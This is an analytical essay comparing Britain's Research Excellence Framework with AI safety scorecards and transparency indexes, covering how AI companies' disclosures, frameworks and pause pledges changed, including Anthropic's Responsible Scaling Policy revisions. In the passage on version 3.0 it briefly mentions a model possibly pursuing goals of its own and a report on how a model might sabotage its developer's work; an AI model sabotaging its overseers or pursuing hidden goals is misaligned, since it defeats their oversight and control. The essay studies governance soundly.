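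The changes in scores since the first edition, in 2023, fit that idea. Amazon rose from 12 to 39 by 2025, while Meta fell from 54 to about 30. Amazon had a reason to improve because it started near the bottom, and Meta may have decided that keeping its lead wasn't worth the effort.

But very high and very low scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement, even when nobody is aiming for the middle. The index also kept only nine of its 100 items unchanged. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same middle group, although neither belongs to the Frontier Model Forum or wrote a report for the index, so they are unlikely to have got there by carefully managing their rank.

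Similar totals can also hide different choices. The table gives the share of items on which each company disclosed enough to earn a point.

| Topic | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired training data | 17% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 8% |
| Computing power and energy | 11% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
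| Safeguards added in training | 60% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Meta, whose model anyone can download, discloses much more than the others about the model itself but earns no points for disclosure about the safeguards added in training. Anthropic and OpenAI do almost the reverse. Wan and colleagues found closely matching disclosures in only two pairs of companies, Amazon with Google and Anthropic with OpenAI.

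All five are secretive about training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits and commercial rivalry, which explain the secrecy more convincingly than the index does, since it gives points for disclosing this information. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from the questions having been in the training data.

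### When copying helps

Whether convergence is good for safety depends on how many companies need to get something right. Every company needs good safeguards against a known danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because a criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. But it may be enough for one company to notice an unknown danger and warn the rest.

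Suppose twelve companies each have an 80 per cent chance of building good safeguards. If they work independently, the chance that all twelve succeed is:

0.8¹² = 7%

If they all copy the same design, which has an 80 per cent chance of being good, the chance is 80 per cent.

Now suppose each company has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a new danger. If they search in different ways, the chance that at least one notices is:

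1 − 0.8¹² = 93%

If they all use the same checklist, they all notice the danger or all miss it, and the chance falls to 20 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and real companies are neither fully independent nor identical. But the same amount of copying can greatly help with one problem and do serious harm with the other.

Copying helps with most of what SaferAI measures. A company that matched its peers' best commitments would score three times the median. To do so, it would have to look beyond Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, because other companies hold 16 of the 65 best scores. NVIDIA, for example, promises regular safety drills, and Naver says it will test its models again every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. Stelling and colleagues point out that smaller developers may find such promises easier to make because they face less pressure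 to carry them out.

Companies can't do much about unknown risks by copying each other, since the highest score in that area is 10 per cent. The most useful example is probably the workstream on unknown risks in OpenAI's old framework. If other companies revived the idea, they would do better to search separately and share their findings than to agree on a common method.

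## Weaker commitments and withdrawal from assessment

A British university can do little to escape the REF. It doesn't write the criteria, and if it submitted nothing, it would get no share of the main research grant. An AI company, by contrast, writes the safety framework that outsiders judge it by, so it can avoid criticism by promising less. It can also ignore a rater's questions without losing funding. Companies have done both, but it is much harder to show that scorecards or laws were the reason.

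### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise that it will test every new model before its own staff can use it. The promise costs little unless a test one day delays something important. If that happens, the company can accept the delay or break the promise, and it will probably choose whichever costs less. So the cost it should expect when it writes the promise is:

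expected cost = chance of a conflict × the smaller of (cost of keeping the promise, cost of breaking it)

Say the chance of a conflict is 20 per cent and the delay from keeping the promise would cost $50 million. If breaking the promise cost only $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, the company would break it, and the expected cost of having made it would be $200,000. If breaking it cost $100 million in fines, lost customers and departing staff, the company would keep it, and the expected cost would be $10 million. Writing "we may test new models" costs nothing in either case.

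A larger penalty for breaking a firm promise makes the promise more believable, but it also makes a company less willing to write one. California's fine looks too small to worry a large developer much, so embarrassment is probably the bigger deterrent.

SaferAI's scoring discourages weaker commitments, because Stelling and colleagues give more credit for firm and detailed promises. If all 65 of their criteria had equal weight, a company that raised its score on one of them from 25 to 75 per cent would gain about 0.8 points out of 100. Under California's law, a company gets no reward for extra promises, and they give it more ways to incur a fine.

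The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. A company might write such a document if it had to publish a framework and was afraid of breaking it. But frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, when Stelling and colleagues found that every company did badly at stating how much risk it would accept. Many of these risks are also hard to measure, so even a company with no fear of fines might avoid numbers.

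### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's record is the best place to look for the effect, because the company has had a framework since 2023 and publicly logs changes to it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy and disclosed several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to allow for the safety margin the policy required.

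Anthropic extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. It explained that the short deadline had led to rushed testing, and that nobody could yet estimate such margins with confidence. Those are good reasons, but a company with a vaguer policy would have had no lapses to disclose.

A change Anthropic made in May 2025 looks more convenient. The company was about to bring in a stricter security standard, and its staff disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders. On 14 May Anthropic excluded such insiders, and the standard took effect the same month. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came mainly from members of the public getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but Anthropic was able to change its own standard just before it had to meet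 it, whereas universities cannot change the definition of four-star research before they are assessed.

Anthropic made these changes before California could fine anyone under SB 53. Embarrassment, or learning what was practical, was enough to make the company weaken its commitments.

### What version 3.0 changed

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company removed that language in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

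| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fell short | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against state-backed theft | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels ahead | Set out for one level ahead |
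| Assessing overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Requirements at each level | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but did not lower any already in place. They also welcome the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to judge the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it went ahead. But the policy requires outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of the report, so in other cases the company is, in their words, "grading its own homework".

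The Roadmap has produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing its results with the jailbreaks that outsiders had found for rewards. It did so in October 2026, nearly three months early. In April it had also met a goal to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. Anthropic sets these goals itself, so it could have met them early because it did good work or because the targets were modest.

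Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Although the timing looks suspicious, Anthropic would have gained little by avoiding the explanation, because it had just published a report on how Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered similar ground.

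Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all regular staff receive complete Risk Reports, and now requires that at least 200 employees do. It has also twice rewritten the remaining threshold for automating AI research. Under the July wording, a model would not cross it if the overall pace of AI progress held steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found that point hard to define.

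None of these revisions restored the pause pledge. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. Stelling and colleagues would presumably give this wording little credit. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current in early December 2026.

### Looking for the influence of ratings and fines

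Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to establish that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. Third, some of the old policy's later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of AI development.

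Anthropic mentions neither ratings nor fines as a reason. It says it could have defined the later levels "in ways that made compliance easy", but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. This is the clearest evidence that a company noticed it could write itself an easy standard. A critic could reply that turning requirements into recommendations for other people has much the same effect.

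SB 53 seems unlikely to have played a part in the revision, although it took effect less than eight weeks before version 3.0. The employee who led the revision had been pushing for it since February 2025. That September, Anthropic publicly supported the bill in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (Anthropic, 2025), which would be odd if the company feared the penalties.

Anthropic also wrote a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published on 19 December 2025. It states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses legal requirements elsewhere. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic could have kept its pause pledge in the Responsible Scaling Policy without risking a fine under SB 53, which makes the law a poor explanation for dropping the pledge. That limit on enforcement is untested, though, and Anthropic says the voluntary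 policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

A company could also reduce the conflict between the law and SaferAI's scores by writing two documents, with bold promises in a voluntary policy and careful ones in the document that regulators enforce. Raters who gave full credit for the bold promises would be rewarding commitments with no legal force.

*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports Anthropic's view that because of SB 53, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge openly. It published the new policy with a long explanation, and the employee added a longer one.

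The ratings should have encouraged Anthropic to keep the pledge, but the penalty for dropping it seems to have been small. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the change, and the institute recommended reversing it. Yet Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and it still had the best grade for safety frameworks. Its grades might have been higher with the pledge in place, but a company looking only at its grades would see little reason to restore the pledge.

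Public scrutiny may weaken commitments in a less direct way. If companies expect critics to punish every retreat, they have a good reason to start with a promise they will never need to weaken. The employee was frustrated that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if they had expected this. This is one person's hindsight, and it concerns public reaction in general rather than scorecards.

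### Clauses tied to competitors

In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have an extremely capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies when competitors are close and even one of them has not contained the risk.

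Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, but Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything.

The old pledge had conditions too. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In the second version it broadened the exception to cover another company reaching dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

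The starting point matters even if a company's wishes stay the same. If two companies each want to match the other's safeguards but can't see them, neither has the evidence it would need to change its own. Both then keep the safeguards they started with, which are strong under the old rule and weak under the new one. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its clauses apply. Auditors whom both companies trusted could supply some of that information.

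The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four cite competitors' behaviour. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They may be harsher judges than most because, as Axios notes, the panel includes several prominent people who worry about advanced AI, and the institute has long campaigned on the issue.

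At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of an industry-wide pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. According to the institute, each proposed pause would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and none specified what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

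Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The institute's finding fits that worry, but it doesn't show that any company copied another. The four companies compete for the same customers and staff, so they could have reached the same conclusion independently.

### Is an honest, weaker promise better?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later accepted it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and later invoke the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

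This is a strong argument against keeping a promise that Anthropic would break, but a weaker defence of what the company put in its place. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither promise would have depended on competitors, and both would have required fairly few resources.

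The old pledge could also be useful if it never led to a pause. While it stood, Anthropic would have drawn heavy criticism for releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Now it can acknowledge a high level of risk in a Risk Report and explain why it is releasing the model anyway, which Williams and Freund don't expect to cause the same alarm. They add that some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe the pledge was firmer than it was. The employee also blames the company for that impression.

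Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still held back a model. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 employees from model-building to safety work. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) describes a delay to public release and limits on employees' use of the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned several recent delays, so the two articles may describe different ones.

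So Anthropic can slow down without having promised to. Its newly listed shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, although a share price can rise in one morning for many reasons. The employee had feared that the old policy might require a pause of years, and a six-week delay is no evidence that a company could survive a pause that long.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry should slow down. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. As in version 3.0, the company recommends more for everyone than it is willing to do alone.

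### Who answers the survey

Companies can also decline to cooperate with the people grading them. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies at first had little or no interest in answering the institute's survey. In December 2025, five of the eight companies answered it (Fortune, 2025). The institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) says this was the first time that five had taken part.

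Five companies also answered in July 2026, but not the same five. Meta answered for the first time, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. The share that answered fell from 63 to 56 per cent because the index had grown from eight companies to nine. Tegmark, however, pointed out that more than half the companies had taken part, and took this as a sign that they care.

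xAI's silence may have cost it a passing grade. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on the one for answering the survey would add 4 ÷ (10 indicators × 6 domains), or about 0.07, to the total score. That would have taken xAI from 0.65 to 0.72, just over the 0.7 needed for a D-. It can't explain most of xAI's fall from a D in December, which required at least 1.0 if the institute was rounding down then too.

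The same credit would not have changed the letter grade of any other company that did not answer. Mistral's score would have risen from 0.33 to 0.40, which is still an F. The answers themselves can raise a score more, as Google's did by describing its unpublished whistleblowing policy, but only if a company has something good to report. A company that expects an F either way may reasonably decide that answering 35 questions is not worth its staff's time.

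It is not clear why xAI stopped answering. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards, but a poor reason not to publish a safety framework, which a company can do however it releases its models.

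A company can't stay out of the index by refusing to answer the survey, because the institute can still grade it on public evidence. Stelling and colleagues, however, scored only companies that had published a framework, so a company could avoid being ranked by not publishing one. Cohere, which did publish a framework, came last in their ranking.

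## What scoring has improved

Some universities have responded to grading by producing more research, and some AI companies by disclosing more. The best evidence for universities comes from comparing British economists and business researchers with American ones. For AI companies, it comes from three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, though the index's yearly averages don't reliably show what changed.

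### More articles and more authors

Banal-Estañol and colleagues, who found no shift from economics to business topics, also asked whether REF 2014 had made British universities more productive. They again compared British universities with weighted mixtures of American ones, matched on their records from 2001 to 2008. They started with 121 American universities that were strong in economics or business, and used the 19 that helped to match at least one British university.

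Between 2009 and 2014, the average British university published 41 more articles than its American match, or about seven a year. The average university in the sample published 69 a year, so the gain was roughly a tenth. The press release, *Research Excellence Framework significantly increases UK university output but not efficiency* (2023), wrongly gives the increase as 41.37 per cent, when 41.37 is the number of extra articles.

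Nearly half of the gain came in 2014, although articles had to be published by the end of 2013 to count. Banal-Estañol and colleagues included the extra year to catch forthcoming articles and ones that had just missed the deadline. If academics had only been rushing to meet the deadline, output should have dipped afterwards, so the high figure for 2014 is some evidence of a real increase.

The number of articles per author did not change significantly. Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that universities produced more by hiring more academics, which Giulia Iori, one of the researchers, calls "simply a redistribution of academics" in the press release. Redistribution within Britain can't be the whole explanation, because a professor who moves from Leeds to Durham takes as many articles from one as they bring to the other, leaving the British average unchanged. The extra authors must have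 come mostly from abroad, from new researchers, or from existing staff who had not been publishing.

The finding that the REF did not raise efficiency is less secure than the finding that it raised output, because the study identifies authors from their publications. Suppose a department has ten lecturers, and five of them publish one article a year each. If the REF pushes the other five to do the same, the department's output doubles, but so does the number of authors, and output per author stays at one. If many of the additional authors in the study were existing staff, the REF may have raised productivity. In Norway, much of the growth in publications came from people who had rarely published before.

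### Were the articles better?

Banal-Estañol and colleagues measured quality by counting articles in journals rated three or higher by an association of business schools, whose scale runs from one to four with an extra grade for the very best. They also made the simpler comparison between the average change in Britain and the average change in the United States. The table gives the estimated effect of REF 2014 per university per year. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

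| Outcome | Matched comparison | Simpler comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | +6.9* | +20.8* |
| Articles in top journals | +1.8 | +14.8* |
| Share of economics articles in top journals | +4.1 points* | +7.6 points* |
| Share of business articles in top journals | +11.3 points* | −1.8 points |

Both methods show more articles and a larger share of economics articles in top journals, but their estimates of the effects differ greatly in size. The matched comparison is more trustworthy because the simpler one assumes that British and American universities would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and for some outcomes their trends were not parallel before 2009. Even the matched estimates are hard to reconcile with each other. An 11-point rise in the business share would mean about six more top articles a year at an average university, but the direct estimate is fewer than two. This may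 be because the study matched universities separately for each outcome.

The journal list is British, and British business schools use it when they hire and promote. Academics in Britain therefore had much more reason than American academics to aim for journals on the list. Some of the apparent gain in quality could be a change in where people sent their articles.

Other changes in Britain could also have raised output. England nearly tripled its maximum tuition fee in 2012, just as the gains began, and this could have raised business schools' income because they attract many students. The simpler comparison still finds an effect after adjusting for income. The matched comparison doesn't adjust for income after 2008, and it would also attribute the effects of any other British change from 2009 onwards to the REF.

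The study measures only what REF 2014 added to the earlier exercises, so it can't show what British research would be like if the government had never graded it.

### Who gained most

The Russell Group, which received 71 per cent of the research money allocated after REF 2014, gained more than other universities. Over the six years, its members published an average of 60 more articles than their American matches, while the other universities published 36 more than theirs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider in top journals, at 39 extra articles compared with six, but was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

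Iori says the recruitment helped elite universities and hurt the ones that lost staff to them. The figures support the claim of benefit better than the claim of harm, because the average university outside the Russell Group also seems to have published more. Universities outside the group also raised the share of their economics articles in top journals by about ten percentage points a year on average, compared with two in the Russell Group. Elite universities had less room to improve because they already published much of their economics in those journals.

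Universities that kept submitting to the economics panel published 85 more articles than their matches, and 36 more in top journals. The six that switched to the business panel, which were already the weakest in economics, showed no significant change in either.

Grading does not always widen the gap between universities. Banal-Estañol and colleagues cite studies of Italy and New Zealand in which universities' scores moved closer together from one exercise to the next. In New Zealand, below-average universities replaced staff and the remaining researchers improved. Scores can also converge because weaker universities learn to prepare better submissions, so the scores are not directly comparable with the British counts of articles.

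### Evidence from other countries

Cross-country studies find smaller effects or none. Banal-Estañol and colleagues describe one by Auranen and Nieminen, which found no straightforward link between financial incentives and the number of publications across eight countries. Another, by Checchi and colleagues, compared 31 countries over time and found that introducing performance-based funding raised the number of publications only temporarily and had some influence on citations.

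Output would rise temporarily if researchers submitted papers they had already written but not published, or moved to journals that the databases cover. The British study covers only one assessment cycle, so it can't establish whether the extra output lasted. National averages are also a crude measure, because countries adopt very different systems, often while changing their research budgets, and weak effects elsewhere could hide a strong effect in one country.

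There is fairly good evidence that the REF increased the number of articles, weaker evidence that it improved their quality, and the weakest evidence that either gain lasts.

### The transparency index rises

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten AI developers on 100 items, and their average score was 37. In May 2024 the average was 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same items and the same standard for earning each point, but it used reports from developers instead of internet searches. Fourteen of the 19 developers asked for reports sent them, and the reports could include information that had never been public.

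On average, these developers disclosed something new on 16.6 items, which added 14.2 points to their scores, roughly two-thirds of the rise. Without this information, the average would have been about 44. AI21 Labs and Writer, for example, disclosed the carbon emissions from building their main models. Six companies released new information about how much computing they had used, which most developers had kept secret.

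Some of the new information was less revealing. Companies' share of the points for disclosing how they treat the workers who prepare training data rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because three companies reported using no outside workers. The other 11 earned 36 per cent. The share for disclosing access to the training data itself fell from 20 to 7 per cent, probably because companies feared lawsuits.

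The index team scored three companies on the same model in both years. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose from 48 to 49, Meta's for Llama 2 from 54 to 60, and AI21's for Jurassic-2 from 25 to 75. Jurassic-2 had not changed, so most of AI21's gain must have come from publishing more, including its first model card for Jurassic-2, which it released while the team was preparing the index. This is about as clear as evidence of scoring's effect gets, but it also shows how much depended on whether a company wanted to take part.

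Developers' 2024 scores seem to have depended more on being asked that year than on having been graded in 2023. The eight developers in both editions averaged 58 in 2024, and the six newcomers averaged within a point of that. However, the newcomers could read the list of items in advance, so they may have learned from the first edition without being in it.

An older audit of face recognition had a different result. Buolamwini and Gebru found that three companies' systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested those companies' systems and added two from other companies. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the first three companies had considerably reduced the differences between groups, while the two added companies had differences about as large as the first three originally had. This is better evidence that outside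 scrutiny can improve a product, because the retest had a comparison group and measured how well the systems worked. But the fault was narrow and easy to measure, which is rarely true of the risks in an AI safety scorecard.

### Why the average fell in 2025

In 2025 the average fell to 40.69, which Wan and colleagues describe as a return to its 2023 level. The table gives the scores of the nine companies that were in the index in both 2024 and 2025, six of them from the start.

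| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| All companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the index covered. The average for the nine companies in the table fell only six points, from 55 to 49. Five developers that had averaged 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four new ones, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 22. Meta and Mistral account for all of the decline among the nine, since the other seven companies' scores rose by an average of 1.6 points.

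The items had changed too. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones, altered 36 and kept nine. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". Now it had to list the abilities it had trained for. A company that claimed outsiders could reproduce its test results had to publish the code and prompts. A few items became easier because companies now had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, instead of all.

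A company can lose points on a stricter test while still publishing everything it used to. The stricter test could easily explain the small declines at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. The rises at IBM and Writer are harder to dismiss because the standard was getting tougher overall. The six companies with scores for all three years averaged 36, then 54, then 43, so they may have kept some of what they gained in 2024.

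### Information that disappeared

In a few cases, companies really did disclose less, publishing a fact about one model and withholding the equivalent fact about a later one. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It also explained in some detail how it caught and banned people who misused GPT-4, but disclosed much less about this for its later model o3. Meta gave the number of chips it used for Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report.

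AI21 had gained more than any other company in 2024, but it too stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its computing use and its carbon emissions for its newer models. It had earlier published these figures because of the index, and it still took part and scored 66.

Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. In 2024 the team scored Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, and in 2025 it scored Medium 3, which Mistral doesn't release for download. Mistral also stopped writing its own report. Some mixture of a new product, less effort, new items and more secrecy caused the fall, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

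Wan and colleagues present such cases as examples and don't count them all, so no one can calculate how much of the decline these cases explain. The cases do show that the new criteria are not the only reason for it. Companies had commercial reasons to disclose less. Google, for instance, argues that publishing its computing use alongside details of its models would help competitors and perhaps attackers.

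Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. One company said it was too busy. Another told the team that this sort of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scores went to such firms.

Still, the 2025 edition probably led companies to publish some useful information. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their weights, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues credit their index with the improvement, though they have an obvious interest in that conclusion and the two studies covered different companies. The team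 publishes the companies' reports, so readers can check what was disclosed, but they can't check the team's claim that the index led companies to create new internal processes.

### Whistleblowing policies

It is much harder to find a company that cites a scorecard as its reason for changing how it operates, rather than what it publishes. Whistleblowing policies are a promising place to look, because raters have asked for them and several companies have acted.

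OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* links the policy to a public row that July over agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. The Future of Life Institute had not yet issued its first index, so a bad grade in it can't have been the cause.

OpenAI published a revised version of its whistleblowing policy in January 2026 and said that rigorous debate helps make AI safe (OpenAI, 2026). The AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, had evaluated the old version and sent OpenAI its findings. OpenAI told the group that it had already started on the revision. Companies may prefer not to admit that critics influenced them, but California's whistleblower protections, which took effect less than two weeks before the new policy appeared,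 are another likely reason for the change.

Anthropic's case is more favourable to the scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy but told the institute in its survey that it planned to share more soon. Shortly afterwards, Transformer reported that the company was about to publish one. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed the fact that no regulator or scandal had forced Anthropic to publish.

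The timing fits the idea that the index encouraged Anthropic, but AIWI had also been lobbying companies in public and in private, and California had just passed its law. Anthropic had openly supported that law, so it may have wanted a public policy anyway. The company does not seem to have credited the index in any statement.

Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to AIWI's campaign with a legal letter demanding that it stop.

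Participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey grew. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) contains answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and by December five companies were taking part. Cumming called this a win for transparency, but it is a modest one because answering a survey does not make a model safer.

### Grades and incidents

There seems to be no study that links a better AI safety grade to fewer or milder incidents. Researchers who study the REF can at least count articles and citations, which exist whether or not anyone grades them. AI safety has no measure of success that is equally easy to count.

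Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that documented AI incidents are increasing and that transparency improved in 2024 before declining in 2025. These trends don't show whether transparency prevents incidents. Many more people use AI than in 2023, so incidents could rise even if each use had become safer. The report also warns that improving a model in one respect, such as safety, can make it worse in another, such as accuracy.

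Companies are hard to compare by their recorded incidents because an open company reveals more of its failures. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and discloses nine, while another has 20 and outsiders discover four. The first is safer and more honest, but a database would list more than twice as many incidents for it. A scorecard that rewarded disclosure could therefore make a company's record look worse even as its conduct improved.

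There are also too few companies to test whether grades track incident rates. The Future of Life Institute graded nine in July 2026, and with so few, even a strong correlation of 0.6 could plausibly be chance. Combining several editions of the scorecard would add less information than it seems to, because the same companies appear in each.

Even perfect records of past incidents would reveal little about the catastrophes that the safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Suppose good safeguards cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The world would probably get through a decade safely either way, with a 90 per cent chance without the safeguards and a 99 per cent chance with them.

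## Assessment rules that reduced distortion

British funding bodies have changed the rules before every research assessment, often to stop something universities had learned to do under the old ones. They don't expect any rules to be neutral. Emmett and Piotrowski (2026), in *Contributions to Knowledge and Understanding Guidance*, told universities on behalf of the REF team that the exercise "inevitably drives behaviour" because money depends on it. Several changes worked as intended, but most of those also created a new problem or made the exercise more expensive.

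### Submitting everyone

Up to and including REF 2014, universities chose which researchers to submit, and each researcher normally had to supply four outputs. Nicholas Stern's government-commissioned review, *Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (2016), recommended submitting everyone who did research. Times Higher Education's *Stern review* (2016) reports that Stern wanted to end the "stigma" of being left out and to describe university research more accurately. The funders adopted this rule for REF 2021 and lowered the requirement to an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time post.

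Departments could no longer improve their averages simply by leaving people out, and the number of researchers submitted rose from about 52,000 to 76,000. But departments could still change people's contracts. The blogger telescoper asked in *Stern Response* (2016), published on the day of Stern's report, what would stop universities from moving large numbers of staff to teaching-only contracts, as had happened in New Zealand. Suffolk did this before the 2020 census date. The cycle of hiring before each deadline also disappeared, although other rule changes may have ended it.

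Universities still had to choose among papers, and the choice was not always even-handed. UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* describes evidence that people with some equality-related characteristics were less likely to have their outputs included or to receive high scores for them, though the numbers were sometimes too small for firm conclusions.

Stern had also expected the reform to save money, because universities would no longer have to decide whom to submit. Times Higher Education's *REF 2014 cost almost £250 million* (2015) gives the cost of the earlier exercise, and Times Higher Education and UKRI give figures for the later one.

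| | REF 2014 | REF 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £246 million | £471 million |
| Funding bodies' own costs | £14 million | £17 million |
| Panel members' time | £19 million | £24 million |
| Preparing impact submissions | £55 million | £141 million |
| Universities' cost per researcher | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| Total as a share of the funding it guided | 2.4% | 3–4% |

If the total cost per researcher had stayed the same, the extra staff would have raised the overall cost to about £360 million. Part of the remaining increase came from letting universities submit between one and five outputs per person. They now had to compare papers across researchers, because one researcher's fifth-best paper might be better than a colleague's second-best. But Technopolis, which made both estimates, changed its method between them, and UKRI puts the rise in universities' costs at only around 50 per cent.

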